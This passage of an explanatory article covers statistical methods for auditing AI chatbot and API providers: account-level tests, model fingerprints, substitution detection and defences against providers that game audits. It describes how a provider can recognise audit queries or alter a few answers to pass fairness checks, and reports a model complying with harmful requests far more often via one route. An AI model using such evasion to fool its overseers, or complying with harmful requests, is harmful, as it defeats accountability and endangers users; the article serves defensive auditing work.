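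The MMD test is poor at detecting subtle changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) compared it with a method that uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens, which some APIs return with the text. They made 290 altered versions of five small models. When they deleted weights, the MMD test became reliable only once half were gone, while the log probability method detected the loss of about one weight in a thousand. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through the gateway OpenRouter returned log probabilities, and an auditor using a consumer app usually has only the text.

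### When the second sample comes from another account

To look for differential treatment, the auditor replaces the reference model with a second group of accounts. The calculation stays the same but no longer requires the model's weights, so the test also works on closed-weight models. Gao and colleagues did something similar with Llama 3.1 405B. It was too large for them to run as a trusted reference, so they measured the distances between four companies' versions of it.

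Here, though, a low p-value shows only that the groups get different answers, not which group, if either, gets the advertised model.

The auditor also loses one way of calculating the p-value. Gao and colleagues had a reference model on their own computers, so they could draw thousands of pairs of samples from it and measure how large the MMD gets when nothing differs. Doing that through consumer accounts would be expensive, so the auditor relies on shuffling the answers already collected, which the team found had similar power. The auditor can also check the design by splitting the duplicate accounts into two groups and repeating the whole analysis. This should give a p-value below 5% only about one time in 20. If it happens much more often, something is wrong with the design.

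The most likely fault is that answers from different accounts aren't exchangeable. An account may be in a product trial, or its stored memory may differ slightly from its twin's. All its answers then lean the same way, and shuffling them one by one breaks up a pattern that has nothing to do with the billing address. The auditor should instead shuffle whole accounts, keeping each account's answers together.

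### How many accounts an audit needs

Repeating a question in one account adds less evidence than asking it in a new one. Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if answers from the same account are no more alike than answers from different accounts in the same group, and 1 if an account always gets the same result. If each account gives m answers, the required number of answers grows by a factor called the design effect:

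design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 50 answers per account and a correlation of 0.05, this is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The loan audit then needs 200 × 3.45 = 690 answers per group, or about 14 accounts of 50 answers each. Even a correlation this small can reflect a substantial difference between accounts, since it is about what would result if a product trial made half the accounts refuse 5% of the time and the other half 20%.

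| Answers per account | Accounts per group, one attribute | Accounts per group, 20 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 370 |
| 10 | 29 | 54 |
| 50 | 14 | 26 |

Asking more questions per account can't fully make up for having too few accounts. At this correlation, even unlimited answers from one account give no more information than 1/ρ = 20 independent answers, so the audit needs at least 10 accounts per group. The auditor won't know the correlation in advance and has to estimate it from a pilot with duplicate accounts.

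Ignoring the correlation is worse than having too few answers, because it produces false findings. An auditor who treated the 700 answers in each group as independent would get a false alarm about 29% of the time, using a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%.

Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, measured this kind of failure with real models. They told ten models to play shoppers with different ages, jobs and incomes, and asked whether each shopper would buy a product that a customer had described. They then split 50 ways of saying "I'd like to buy a pair of sneakers" into two halves and compared the answers to each half. Since every sentence was about sneakers, any reported difference was a false alarm. With 50 shoppers, a standard test that treated each shopper as independent reported a difference 31% to 72% of the time for nine of the models;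 the tenth always answered yes. A wording that made one shopper more likely to buy tended to have the same effect on the others, so the 50 shoppers provided much less evidence than 50 independent ones would have. False alarms fell to between 2% and 8% with a permutation test that kept all the answers to a wording together.

In their study, the wording corresponds to the account in the loan audit. They also found that using more wordings helped more than repeating each one more often. For Mistral's 14B model, with 100 answers per shopper about each product, asking 20 wordings five times each always detected the difference between sneakers and boots, while asking five wordings 20 times each detected it about half the time. This is another reason to use several scripts for each identity when accounts reveal an attribute in conversation.

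A test that shuffles whole accounts between groups also needs a minimum number of accounts. Six accounts can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways. Swapping the two groups doesn't change the size of the gap between them, so at least two of the 20 divisions match the real gap, and the p-value can't fall below 2/20, or 10%, however different the answers are. With four accounts per group, the p-value can fall to 2.9%. Meeting the 0.25% threshold for 20 attributes takes at least six accounts per group.

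### Changes that affect few requests

So far the chatbot has treated every request from the poor district the same way. If it alters only a fraction p of requests, the chance that n random requests all escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n ≈ 3 / p

requests for a 95% chance of meeting at least one altered answer. For p = 0.0003, as with Fable 5's hidden limits, that is 10,000. The same formula can set an upper limit. If an auditor checks 1,000 random requests and finds nothing, the share of altered requests is probably below 0.3%.

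The calculation assumes that the auditor can recognise each altered answer, for instance because the metadata names another model. If the only sign is a higher refusal rate, an audit needs far more data. Suppose the chatbot raises its refusal rate from 10% to 20% on one request in ten from the poor district. The group's overall rate is then 11%, and the auditor needs about 14,700 answers per group to tell it from 10%. If the chatbot does so on only 0.03% of requests, the auditor needs about 1.6 billion, so random sampling won't find the change. The MMD also shrinks when few answers are altered. If the chatbot alters a fraction p of them, the MMD is p² times what it would be if every answer were altered.

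Choosing the right requests can make a difference between groups of users easier to detect. If a filter reacts to 30% of questions about one subject, ten questions on that subject have a 97% chance of triggering it at least once, and the auditor can compare the groups on that subject alone. However, it is hard to know which subject to try.

Even that fails if only certain customers get altered answers. The fraction p is an average over all traffic, so an outside account's own rate may be zero. If all the traffic affected by Fable 5's limits had come from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, each sending an average amount of traffic, at least 30% of their requests would have been affected and nobody else's. An auditor with an ordinary account could then send a million requests without getting an altered answer, even though an affected customer could get one within ten. An audit would need a random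 sample of about 3,000 organisations to have a 95% chance of including an affected one. It is more practical to recruit customers whom a provider would have reason to treat differently and compare their answers with those from a newly created account.

### Real differences with another cause

Some differences between groups are real but have nothing to do with the attribute under test. A low p-value doesn't show whether the attribute, such as a billing address, caused the difference, and collecting more answers only makes the difference look more certain.

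Updates are one cause. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the log probabilities. They found 37 suspected changes, an average of 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a four-month audit would have about a one in four chance of encountering a change. Fireworks endpoints had 2.2 suspected changes a year, while the 19 OpenAI endpoints had none. No provider confirmed a change. When the team asked, two providers declined to give details and two didn't reply.

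Server load can also make answers differ. Chauvin and colleagues saw log probabilities fluctuate on endpoints that appeared unchanged. An auditor who tests one group in the morning and the other in the evening could mistake the effect of server load for discrimination.

Changes to consumer products can be harder to recognise because they reach different users at different times. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its programming tool in spring 2026 to three changes. On 4 March the company reduced how much the model reasons by default. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from any session that had once been idle for more than an hour. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the model worse at coding. Each change affected a different part of the traffic, so together they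 looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic couldn't reproduce the problems at first, partly because two unrelated experiments interfered. While the bug was active, an auditor who left only one group of sessions idle for more than an hour would have found a real difference between the groups that was unrelated to who the users were.

Asking both groups at the same time keeps an update or busy period from affecting only one of them. If the attribute is assigned at random, accounts in a product trial are split between the groups by chance, and shuffling whole accounts allows for that chance. Random assignment can't help if the attribute is the country and the company introduces a new version country by country. Users in the two countries then do get different answers, but perhaps only for a few weeks, so the auditor should repeat the audit later before describing the difference as a lasting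 policy.

A cheap monitor can show whether the model changed during an audit. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly checks with their method would cost $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, against $146 for Model Equality Testing. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also keeps costs down by examining only the first token of each answer. These monitors work on APIs, so they would have missed Anthropic's three changes, which did not affect its API.

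### Looking at the results too often

Checking the results as answers come in and stopping as soon as the p-value drops below 5% causes more false alarms, because each check is another chance for random variation to cross the threshold. An auditor who planned 200 answers per group but tested after every 20 would raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 19%. The simplest solution is to set the number of answers beforehand and test once. An auditor who needs to stop early can divide the threshold by the number of checks, as with the Bonferroni correction, and require a p-value below 0.5% at each of the ten.

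Permanent monitoring with hourly tests at the 5% threshold would produce about 440 false alarms a year on a single endpoint. Chauvin and colleagues therefore reported a change only if their measure of difference rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also passed a fixed minimum. This rule excluded ordinary fluctuations and probably some small real changes.

### Whether the difference matters

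The p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the number of answers, so a tiny difference becomes statistically significant in a large enough audit. With about 58,000 answers per group, an auditor would usually detect that a chatbot refuses one group 10% of the time and another 10.5%, a difference few customers would notice.

In the 2024 survey, Gao and colleagues flagged the Llama 3.1 8B endpoints of both Fireworks and Groq. On a set of programming problems, Fireworks' version solved 68%, about the same as the 67% for Meta's full-precision weights, while Groq's solved 26%. Flagging both was justified because the test checks whether the distributions differ, not whether one is worse. Across all the versions the researchers compared, a larger MMD was moderately associated with a larger gap in accuracy.

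An auditor should therefore report the size of the difference and its uncertainty beside the p-value. With 20 refusals in one set of 200 independent answers and 40 in another, the gap is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 17. The p-value is below 1%, but the data are compatible with the poor district getting anywhere from a few more refusals to more than twice as many.

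The size of an MMD is harder to interpret than a gap in percentage points, so it needs something to compare it with. Gao and colleagues used the distances between known models, and found that Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. *Testing for LLM response differences* (Acharyya, Priebe and Helm, 2025) proposes testing whether a difference exceeds what harmless rewordings of the question would cause, which suits matched accounts better. If changing the billing address alters the answers less than changing "Should I" to "Would it be wise to", the difference probably matters little to the user, though a small average shift could still include a dangerous change to a few answers.

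The same care applies when an audit finds no difference. If both districts had 20 refusals in 200 answers, the true rates could still differ by about 6 percentage points in either direction. To claim that a chatbot treats the two districts alike, the auditor has to decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable, then collect enough answers to rule out anything larger.

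## Testing which model produced the answers

A two-sample test can't show which model wrote the answers, which matters if an auditor suspects that some customers are getting a cheaper model. Asking the chatbot which model it is is unreliable. When Cai and colleagues added "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI" to the system prompts of three models made by other companies, the models usually claimed to be LLaMA. Without that instruction, they could name their family and developer, but they answered questions about their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time.

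Examining the text works better, but in 2025 Cai and colleagues showed that a provider could defeat the methods then available by using a very similar substitute or by substituting it for only some requests. Earlier work had found text classifiers about 98% accurate at telling different models apart, but the same kind of classifier did no better than guessing when it had to separate a model from its own 8-bit version. Test scores barely differed either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits. When an 8-bit version answered a fifth of the requests, Model Equality Testing detected it about 5% of the time, which was no higher than the test's false alarm rate.

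Three newer kinds of test partly overcome these limitations. One looks for patterns typical of the model in very short answers, another measures how likely a trusted copy of the model is to produce the returned text, and the third uses the token probabilities that some APIs return.

### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own biases. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53. He asked 165 models ten such questions in four languages, about numbers, colours, cities and coin flips, at a total cost of $34.44.

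To compare two models' answers to a question, he used the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

where P and Q are the two distributions of answers, M is their average and H is entropy, a measure in bits of how spread out a distribution is. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. Averaged over all 40 combinations of question and language, two halves of the same model's answers were typically 0.14 apart, and those of different models 0.46.

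An auditor can accept a provider's claim if its answers fall within a chosen distance of a trusted sample. With the distance set to make the two error rates equal, the test rejected 7.3% of true claims and accepted 7.3% of false ones. With only eight of the 40 combinations, or about 120 requests, both rates were 10.6%. The test is accurate enough for screening but not for an accusation. Even at the 7.3% rate, an auditor who checked 20 honest accounts would wrongly flag at least one about 78% of the time (1 − 0.927²⁰).

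Providers' software and settings can also shift the fingerprint. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers serving the same model, and in ten pairs the fingerprints were further apart than those of the closest 5% of pairs of different models. A very close match between two supposedly different models is more informative than a mismatch. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, was 0.141 from an open-weight Qwen3 model, about the distance between two halves of one model's answers.

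Fingerprints need a trusted sample of answers but not the model's weights, so they also work on closed-weight models if the auditor trusts the developer's own API. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. They asked each endpoint five multiple-choice questions 50 times each and compared the answers with 1,000 stored reference answers per question. A chi-squared test gave a p-value for each question, and they combined the five with

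C = (1/5) Σ_j tan[π(½ − p_j)]

p = ½ − arctan(C)/π

Combining the p-values this way lets one revealing question outweigh four uninformative ones. If one p-value is 0.0001 and the other four are 0.5, the combined value is about 0.0005. For the four models in the cost analysis, over 99.5% of decisions were correct, and an audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

The test often rejected the right model when its settings changed. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit after the larger changes, such as a system prompt that gave it a persona. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits after minor changes. A mismatch therefore shows that something differs from the reference, but not necessarily the model.

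### Scoring the text with a copy of the claimed model

Honest providers choose their own temperatures, penalties for repeating words, and default system prompts, usually without documenting them. These settings don't replace the model the customer paid for, and changing the temperature doesn't save the provider money as a cheaper model would. An auditor who counted every such change as substitution would accuse honest providers. The auditor should check whether any legitimate way of serving the claimed model could explain the answers.

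Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test around that question. It requires a local copy of the claimed model, so it works only with open weights:

1. Send 200 different prompts and collect one answer to each.
2. Run the copy over each answer. At every position, calculate the surprisal of the token that appeared, s = −log q_T(token), where q_T is the probability the copy gives it at temperature T. Calculate also the average surprisal the copy would expect there, H, and its variance, σ².
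3. Give each answer a score, z(T) = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²), adding over its tokens. An answer that the copy could easily have written scores near 0, and one full of unexpected tokens scores high.
4. Try every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01, and keep the one at which the scores of all the answers add up to nearly zero.
5. Count the answers that still score above 3.
6. Compare that count with a threshold. To set it, run the copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and find the count that each exceeds in only 5% of simulated audits. The threshold is the highest of these counts.

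Suppose an answer has 30 tokens and, at each position, the copy gives one token a 90% chance and another 10%. At temperature 1, an answer contains three of the unlikely tokens on average. An answer with k of them scores about 0.61 × (k − 3), so it needs at least eight to score above 3, which happens to 0.8% of honest answers. If an honest provider uses a temperature of 1.5 instead, unlikely tokens become nearly twice as common, and 19% of its answers contain eight or more. An auditor who scored those answers at temperature 1 would count about 38 in 200 as suspicious instead of two. If the auditor scored them at 1.5, fewer than one in 200 would score above 3.

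If a substitute model writes a tenth of the answers, the fitted temperature depends mostly on the other nine tenths. The test can detect this partial substitution because the substitute's unusual word choices then stay above the threshold in individual answers.

Mei and colleagues ran the test on 26 honest endpoints serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma 4 31B, and the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. To simulate cheating, they mixed real answers from other models into the claimed model's. When 10% of the answers came from a substitute, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. The 200 requests cost less than $0.16, and the test also needed two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. Model Equality Testing, calibrated to tolerate the same range of settings, detected none of the 10% substitutions they tried it on.

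The table gives the power for each substitute. Short answers had up to 30 tokens at a fixed temperature, and long ones up to 400 at the provider's default settings.

| Claimed model | Substitute on 10% of requests | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from another company | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
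| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

A provider that kept some customers on the previous release could therefore go undetected. On long answers from the developer's platform, the test's power stayed at or below 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them diverted, the largest share tested. If an account got the substitute every time, step 4 would fit the temperature to the substitute's answers and could hide part of the difference. A one-word fingerprint is a better first check for that case.

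The test tolerates only changes that resemble those in its list of configurations. The developer's own Qwen endpoint appears to penalise repetition, and the test flagged it in 27% of audits when Mei and colleagues left penalties off the list. One endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits on short answers and 99% on long ones, although the list included a default system prompt. Conversely, endpoints using 4-bit weights nearly always passed on short answers. API-TAIL therefore solves much of the partial substitution problem that Cai and colleagues raised, but it is much less effective against quantisation.

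### Tracking token probabilities

Each time Chauvin and colleagues send their one-letter prompt, they record the log probabilities of the most likely candidates for the first token, usually between 5 and 20 of them. If a candidate is missing from one response, they give it the lowest value in that response. They then average each token's log probability over one set of responses (a_i) and over another (b_i), and calculate

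S = (1/n) Σ_i |a_i − b_i|

for the n tokens that appeared. A permutation test shows whether S is larger than chance would produce. On models with up to 8 billion parameters, this could detect a single step of fine-tuning, meaning one small update to the weights from one training example.

Log probabilities can reveal subtle substitution wherever an API returns them. Cai and colleagues compared them with those of a local copy of the model, which outsiders can't do for closed-weight models. Chauvin and colleagues compared an endpoint's log probabilities with its earlier ones, so they could also monitor GPT-4.1, which is closed-weight. Their method misses an endpoint that has served the wrong model from the start, because it shows no change. It also can't tell a new model from new software or hardware.

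Adapters are harder to detect. Chauvin and colleagues tested LoRA, a common kind. After 256 training steps, it had changed a small Qwen model's weights about as much as one step of ordinary fine-tuning, and every method they compared struggled to detect the change. However, they trained very gently, and an adapter built to change what users notice would probably be easier to detect.

A provider can also make the method more expensive or block it. In September 2025, requests through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 tokens of GPT-4.1 output started to fail.

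### Estimating how many requests go to another model

An average distance is a poor measure when a provider diverts only some requests. Suppose the claimed model always picks 42 and the substitute always picks 47, so that a single 47 would reveal the substitution. If the provider diverts a tenth of requests, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the claimed model's distribution is still only 0.05, less than the typical 0.075 that Bruckner found between two halves of one model's answers to a single question.

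Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, count such giveaways, which they call tells. Their method, IRIS, asks for short random strings, such as a row of digits, and trains a classifier on answers from a trusted reference and a set of possible substitutes. A tell is an answer that the classifier considers very untypical of the claimed model. If a is the rate of tells from the claimed model, q the rate from the substitute and f the rate from the endpoint under test, then

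share of requests diverted ≈ (f − a) / (q − a)

With a = 2%, q = 80% and f = 25%, the estimate is 29%.

Zhang and colleagues built mixtures from the real answers of 17 models on OpenRouter. When 30% of requests were diverted to a substitute model, a test using 80 requests detected the substitution 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. The estimated share of diverted requests was typically within 4 percentage points of the true share. These results exclude 54 of the 272 pairs of models, which were too alike to separate reliably. When the substitute wasn't among the models the classifier knew, the average detection rate was 78%, and the formula gave only a minimum for the share of diverted requests.

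The number of requests needed depends on how easily the two models' answers can be told apart. In the most favourable comparison, a 40% diversion took about 8 requests to detect, 20% took 16, 10% took 32 and 5% took 64. If the answers overlap heavily, halving the diverted share roughly quadruples the number of requests needed.

Temperature has little effect on IRIS. Changing only the temperature produced an estimated diversion of 4%, compared with 53% for a change of model. But IRIS flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same open-weight model, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to quantisation and differences in low-level software. An auditor who wants to know whether a company swapped models still has to rule out these causes.

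### What gateways have served

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial gateways, which they anonymised. Their system, GateScope, sends 55 questions on mathematics, science, world events and geography, and requires all answers in the same format. It records features such as whether the answer is right and the number and length of the reasoning steps. The researchers trained classifiers on 24 models accessed through the developers' own APIs, then measured how often each gateway's answers looked like the claimed model's.

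OpenAI's GPT-5 endpoint passed 97% of the time. Four of the nine gateways that offered GPT-5 scored above 90%, but one scored 35% and another 13%. A gateway's score for one model didn't predict its score for another. One gateway scored 94% for GPT-5 and 58% for Claude Sonnet 4, so an auditor has to test the model that the customer uses.

A hidden prompt could change the length and style that the classifier relies on, so these scores do not measure the share of genuine answers. Lin and colleagues conclude only that some gateways may send requests to a different model. They also tested recall in a 25-turn conversation. GPT-4o on the official API recalled the user's details near the end in all five runs, but the model on one gateway did so in only one. That gateway may have used a weaker model or cut off the beginning of the conversation. Another gateway charged 62.8% more than its published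 prices implied.

Substitution may be more common among unofficial resellers. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey of these "shadow APIs" in which 45.8% of endpoints failed a fingerprint check. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

Requests to the same model name can also get different behaviour with no sign that anyone swapped the model. *the name is not the model*, a 2026 case study, describes sending 100 harmful requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview through OpenRouter and directly to Google at the same time. According to a panel of eleven AI graders, the model complied with 57% of them through OpenRouter and 12% through Google. Two routes within OpenRouter also behaved differently, though both reported the same dated version. By a simpler measure, that version's compliance rate fell from 57% to 19% over twelve days.

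The study covers one model and relies on OpenRouter's own labels for the routes. When the author repeated the test, 36 of the 100 decisions changed, though the overall rate through OpenRouter stayed at 57%. The difference between routes could have come from different weights, a hidden prompt or something else in the served system. Whatever the cause, how cautious the assistant was depended on the route, and users couldn't tell this from the version name.

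### Comparing accounts with one another

To test whether some users get a different model, an auditor can run the same fingerprint from many accounts and compare the results. Suppose the audit has 12 accounts in a rich district and 12 in a poor one, and each account asks Miao and colleagues' five questions 50 times. The auditor calculates the distance between every pair of accounts. If the provider serves everyone the same way, all the distances will resemble those between duplicate accounts. If it gives some accounts another model, the accounts should form separate clusters, much as the Instacart shoppers in Saint Paul fell into price groups. The auditor can then shuffle whole accounts between the districts to test whether the clusters match the districts more closely than chance would explain.

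This comparison needs no reference model, so it works on closed-weight models. Undocumented settings cause fewer false alarms, because a temperature or default prompt that applies to everyone affects all the accounts equally. If the settings depend on the user, that is also differential treatment, and the fingerprint's sensitivity to settings helps detect it.

API-TAIL can also help here, although it is designed to tolerate changes in temperature. When Mei and colleagues requested honest Qwen answers at temperature 0.5, the test's fitted temperature averaged 0.498, so an auditor could compare the fitted temperatures of two groups of accounts. If the provider diverts some of every account's requests, the accounts may not form clusters, but the IRIS formula can estimate the diverted share for each account and show whether one group's share is higher.

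Once the clusters are clear, a reference library can help identify the models behind them. In Miao and colleagues' simulations, ten answers per question were enough to pick the right model out of 15 candidates 99.9% of the time, provided it was one of them.

On an API, 24 such audits of Claude Sonnet 5.5 would cost about $1.15. Consumer apps are much harder to audit. The design requires 6,000 separate chats, the auditor can't fix the temperature, and the app's memory may let earlier answers influence later ones. Many apps also let the model reason before it answers, which can change the numbers it picks most often. Bruckner excluded models whose reasoning he couldn't turn off. The auditor would have to build the fingerprint from the app's own answers and use duplicate accounts to check that the fingerprint is stable.

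The main case these tests miss is a provider that keeps the same weights but changes the model's behaviour only on certain subjects. Fable 5's hidden limits, for example, would probably not have affected a request for a random number. A steering vector or an instruction to promote one lender could likewise have no effect until someone asked about the relevant subject. Likelihood scoring could include questions on those subjects, but it needs open weights, so outsiders can't use it on Claude or GPT-6. An auditor who suspects biased loan advice therefore still has to ask matched accounts about loans, even if every account passes the fingerprint test.

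## Auditing a provider that may recognise the test

Matched accounts, two-sample tests and model fingerprints all work only if the auditor gets the same service as a customer. A provider that can tell auditors from customers could behave well only for auditors and pass all three checks.

Outside AI, Uber used a program called Greyball to identify officials who posed as riders to collect evidence against the company, and showed them a fake version of its app, according to CBS News' *Uber Deploys Secret Weapon Against Undercover Regulators*. Fortune (2017) reports that Uber identified them partly by how they used the app and partly by their payment cards. After The New York Times revealed the program, Uber said it would stop using it against officials.

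Regulators tested Meta with predictable searches. A Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2025) describes internal documents in which Meta staff noted that Japanese regulators were searching its public ad library as a "simple test" of how well it tackled scams. Staff identified the search terms people in Japan used most to find fraudulent ads. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Meta then ran those searches repeatedly and removed the scam ads that came up, which cleaned up the search results but barely reduced the total number of scam ads. A former Meta fraud investigator called this "regulatory theatre". Meta rejected that description and said the removals were genuine enforcement.

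An AI provider could recognise the auditor's account or questions. An account that asks for a random number 50 times doesn't look much like a customer's. Miao and colleagues warn that a gateway could look for prompts that seem to come from an audit and send only those to the advertised model, so customers might get a substitute more often than the audit suggests.

### What a single audit channel can prove

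Regulators often have to announce an audit in advance, and the company may set up a dedicated channel to answer their questions. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, prove that passing such an audit shows only that the channel complies. The argument runs as follows:

1. The auditor sends questions through the channel and calculates a measure of fairness from the answers.
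2. The provider sees the questions and knows the measure.
3. If its ordinary service would pass, the provider returns the ordinary answers.
4. If its ordinary service would fail, the provider finds other answers to the same questions that would pass, and returns those. Such answers must exist for the audit to have any point, since otherwise every provider would fail.
5. The auditor sees passing answers in both cases and has nothing to compare them with.

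Asking more questions through the same channel doesn't help, because the provider can treat them the same way as the earlier ones. An audit that finds a violation is still informative, because a provider has little reason to fake one.

The researchers simulated this with a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000. It gave women positive predictions at 24% of the rate for men, far below the 80% threshold in US employment guidelines. The simulated audit channel passed once it changed 32% of women's negative predictions to positive, although the model behind it was as unequal as before.

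### How few changes hide a small gap

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculated how many answers a provider has to change. They studied models that answer yes or no, such as one that approves or rejects loans. If d is the difference between two groups' approval rates and ε is the largest difference the auditor allows, the provider must change at least

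m = (|d| − ε) × n_min

answers, where n_min is the number of questions about the smaller group. In an audit of 400 questions, half about each group, one changed answer moves a group's rate by 1/200, or 0.005. Two changes therefore hide a gap that exceeds the limit by 0.01. Unbalanced audits are even easier to fool. If only 40 of the 400 questions concerned the smaller group, a single change there would hide 0.025.

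In an audit this small, random variation would hide a gap of 0.01 anyway, but a provider could hide a larger gap without changing many more answers. The earlier loan audit had 20 refusals in 200 answers for the rich district and 40 in 200 for the poor one. If the provider answered six of those 40 refused questions, the p-value would rise above 5%.

The auditor can catch such changes with comparison queries, questions whose true answers the auditor already knows, for example from asking the ordinary public service. A provider that changes the answer to one of them gives itself away. The chance of catching it is

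1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

Here n is the number of questions in the audit, m is the number of answers the provider changes, and k is the number of comparison queries. The probability that the provider can't tell a comparison query from any other question, and so doesn't know to leave its answer unchanged, is q.

With q = 1, m = 2, n = 400 and k = 50, each comparison query has a 0.5% chance of being one that the provider changed. The auditor's chance of catching the tampering is therefore 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. If the provider can spot half of the comparison queries, this falls to 12%. Hiding a gap of 0.1 would take 20 changes, and the auditor would have a 92% chance of catching the tampering with the same 50 queries if the provider couldn't spot any of them.

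The formula assumes that an honest provider always gives the same answer to a question, but a chatbot's answers can vary. A single unexpected answer is evidence of tampering only if the ordinary service would almost never give it. Questions with one stable answer therefore make the best comparison queries. For other questions, the auditor needs a two-sample test.

### Hiding which answers count

In August 2026, Godinot and colleagues published their own defence, an oblivious audit, in which the provider doesn't learn which of its answers the auditor uses. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate questions. The provider answers all of them, then sends the auditor a digest, a short code that commits it to those answers without revealing them. The auditor picks a random subset and fetches only those answers through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for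 looking up a database entry without the database's owner learning which one.

The cryptography takes little time. One lookup took about a millisecond in a 128-kilobyte database and 3.6 seconds in an 8-gigabyte one. The greater burden is that the provider has to answer many questions that the auditor never looks at.

The researchers compared this design with an ordinary audit on models trained with three datasets. In each case, the provider wanted to hide half the gap between two groups, and the auditor examined the same number of answers under both designs. The table shows how often 50 comparison queries would catch the provider, assuming q = 0.8.

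| Prediction and groups compared | Ordinary audit | Oblivious audit |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, by race | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card default, by gender | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The hate speech results are poor because the gap was tiny and the smaller group made up only 8% of the data.

The table probably overstates the advantage of the oblivious audit. That advantage comes from the provider's uncertainty. A random sample may show a larger gap than the full set, so a cautious provider has to overcorrect. Spreading changes over a larger set doesn't itself make them easier to catch, since ten changes among 2,000 answers are the same share as two among 400. Godinot and colleagues calculated how much correction would guarantee an 80% chance of passing, and in all seven of their comparisons it was more than the entire gap. They therefore assumed that the provider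 would remove all of the gap instead of half, which is why the share of answers changed doubled. But their theorem shows only that this much correction is enough, and a provider that accepted more risk could pass with fewer changes.

The provider still knows that an audit is under way and which questions are in the candidate set. It could answer all of them with a better-behaved model than the one its customers get, and only the comparison queries would reveal this. Having the provider process encrypted questions it can't read would prevent this, but Godinot and colleagues consider that currently too demanding for general use.

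*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) proposes auditing the queries that real customers sent while the service was running. The auditor sends no questions, so the provider can't behave well only for the auditor. The provider has to prove, without revealing its recorded answers, that they meet a fairness limit, and the design aims to stop it from falsifying the records.

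### Knowing what plausible answers look like

An auditor who knows roughly how an honest model would answer can look for suspicious errors. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) give the auditor a set of examples with known correct answers. A provider that alters answers to look fair will usually get more of these examples wrong, so the auditor checks the error rate as well as the gap between groups.

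The auditor has to keep the examples secret. The researchers prove that if a provider knows what the auditor considers plausible, it can always choose answers that look both fair and honest. A public benchmark is therefore a poor basis for this kind of audit.

The researchers tested the defence on predictions of employment from US census data and on labels for photographs of celebrities. They simulated a dishonest provider by applying four standard methods for making models fairer only to the answers the auditor would see. The provider could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. The researchers then set a limit on the error rate and increased the audit from 100 examples to 5,000. The unfairness the provider could hide fell to zero for only one task, recognising whether a person was smiling. On harder tasks, even honest models make many mistakes, so the auditor has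 to tolerate more errors, and a dishonest provider can hide its changes among them.

This seriously limits audits of chatbots. An auditor can know the answer to an arithmetic problem, but the question of whether someone should take out a payday loan may have several reasonable answers. Secret comparison queries with clear answers can show whether the audit channel uses a weaker or different model, but they reveal little about slanted advice.

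New questions also help against a provider that has prepared for a known test. *AgentProv* (2026), which identifies models by how they use software tools, notes that a provider could escape detection by recognising familiar test questions and replaying saved answers from the claimed model. A provider can't prepare answers to questions it has never seen, so it has to answer those with the substitute model.

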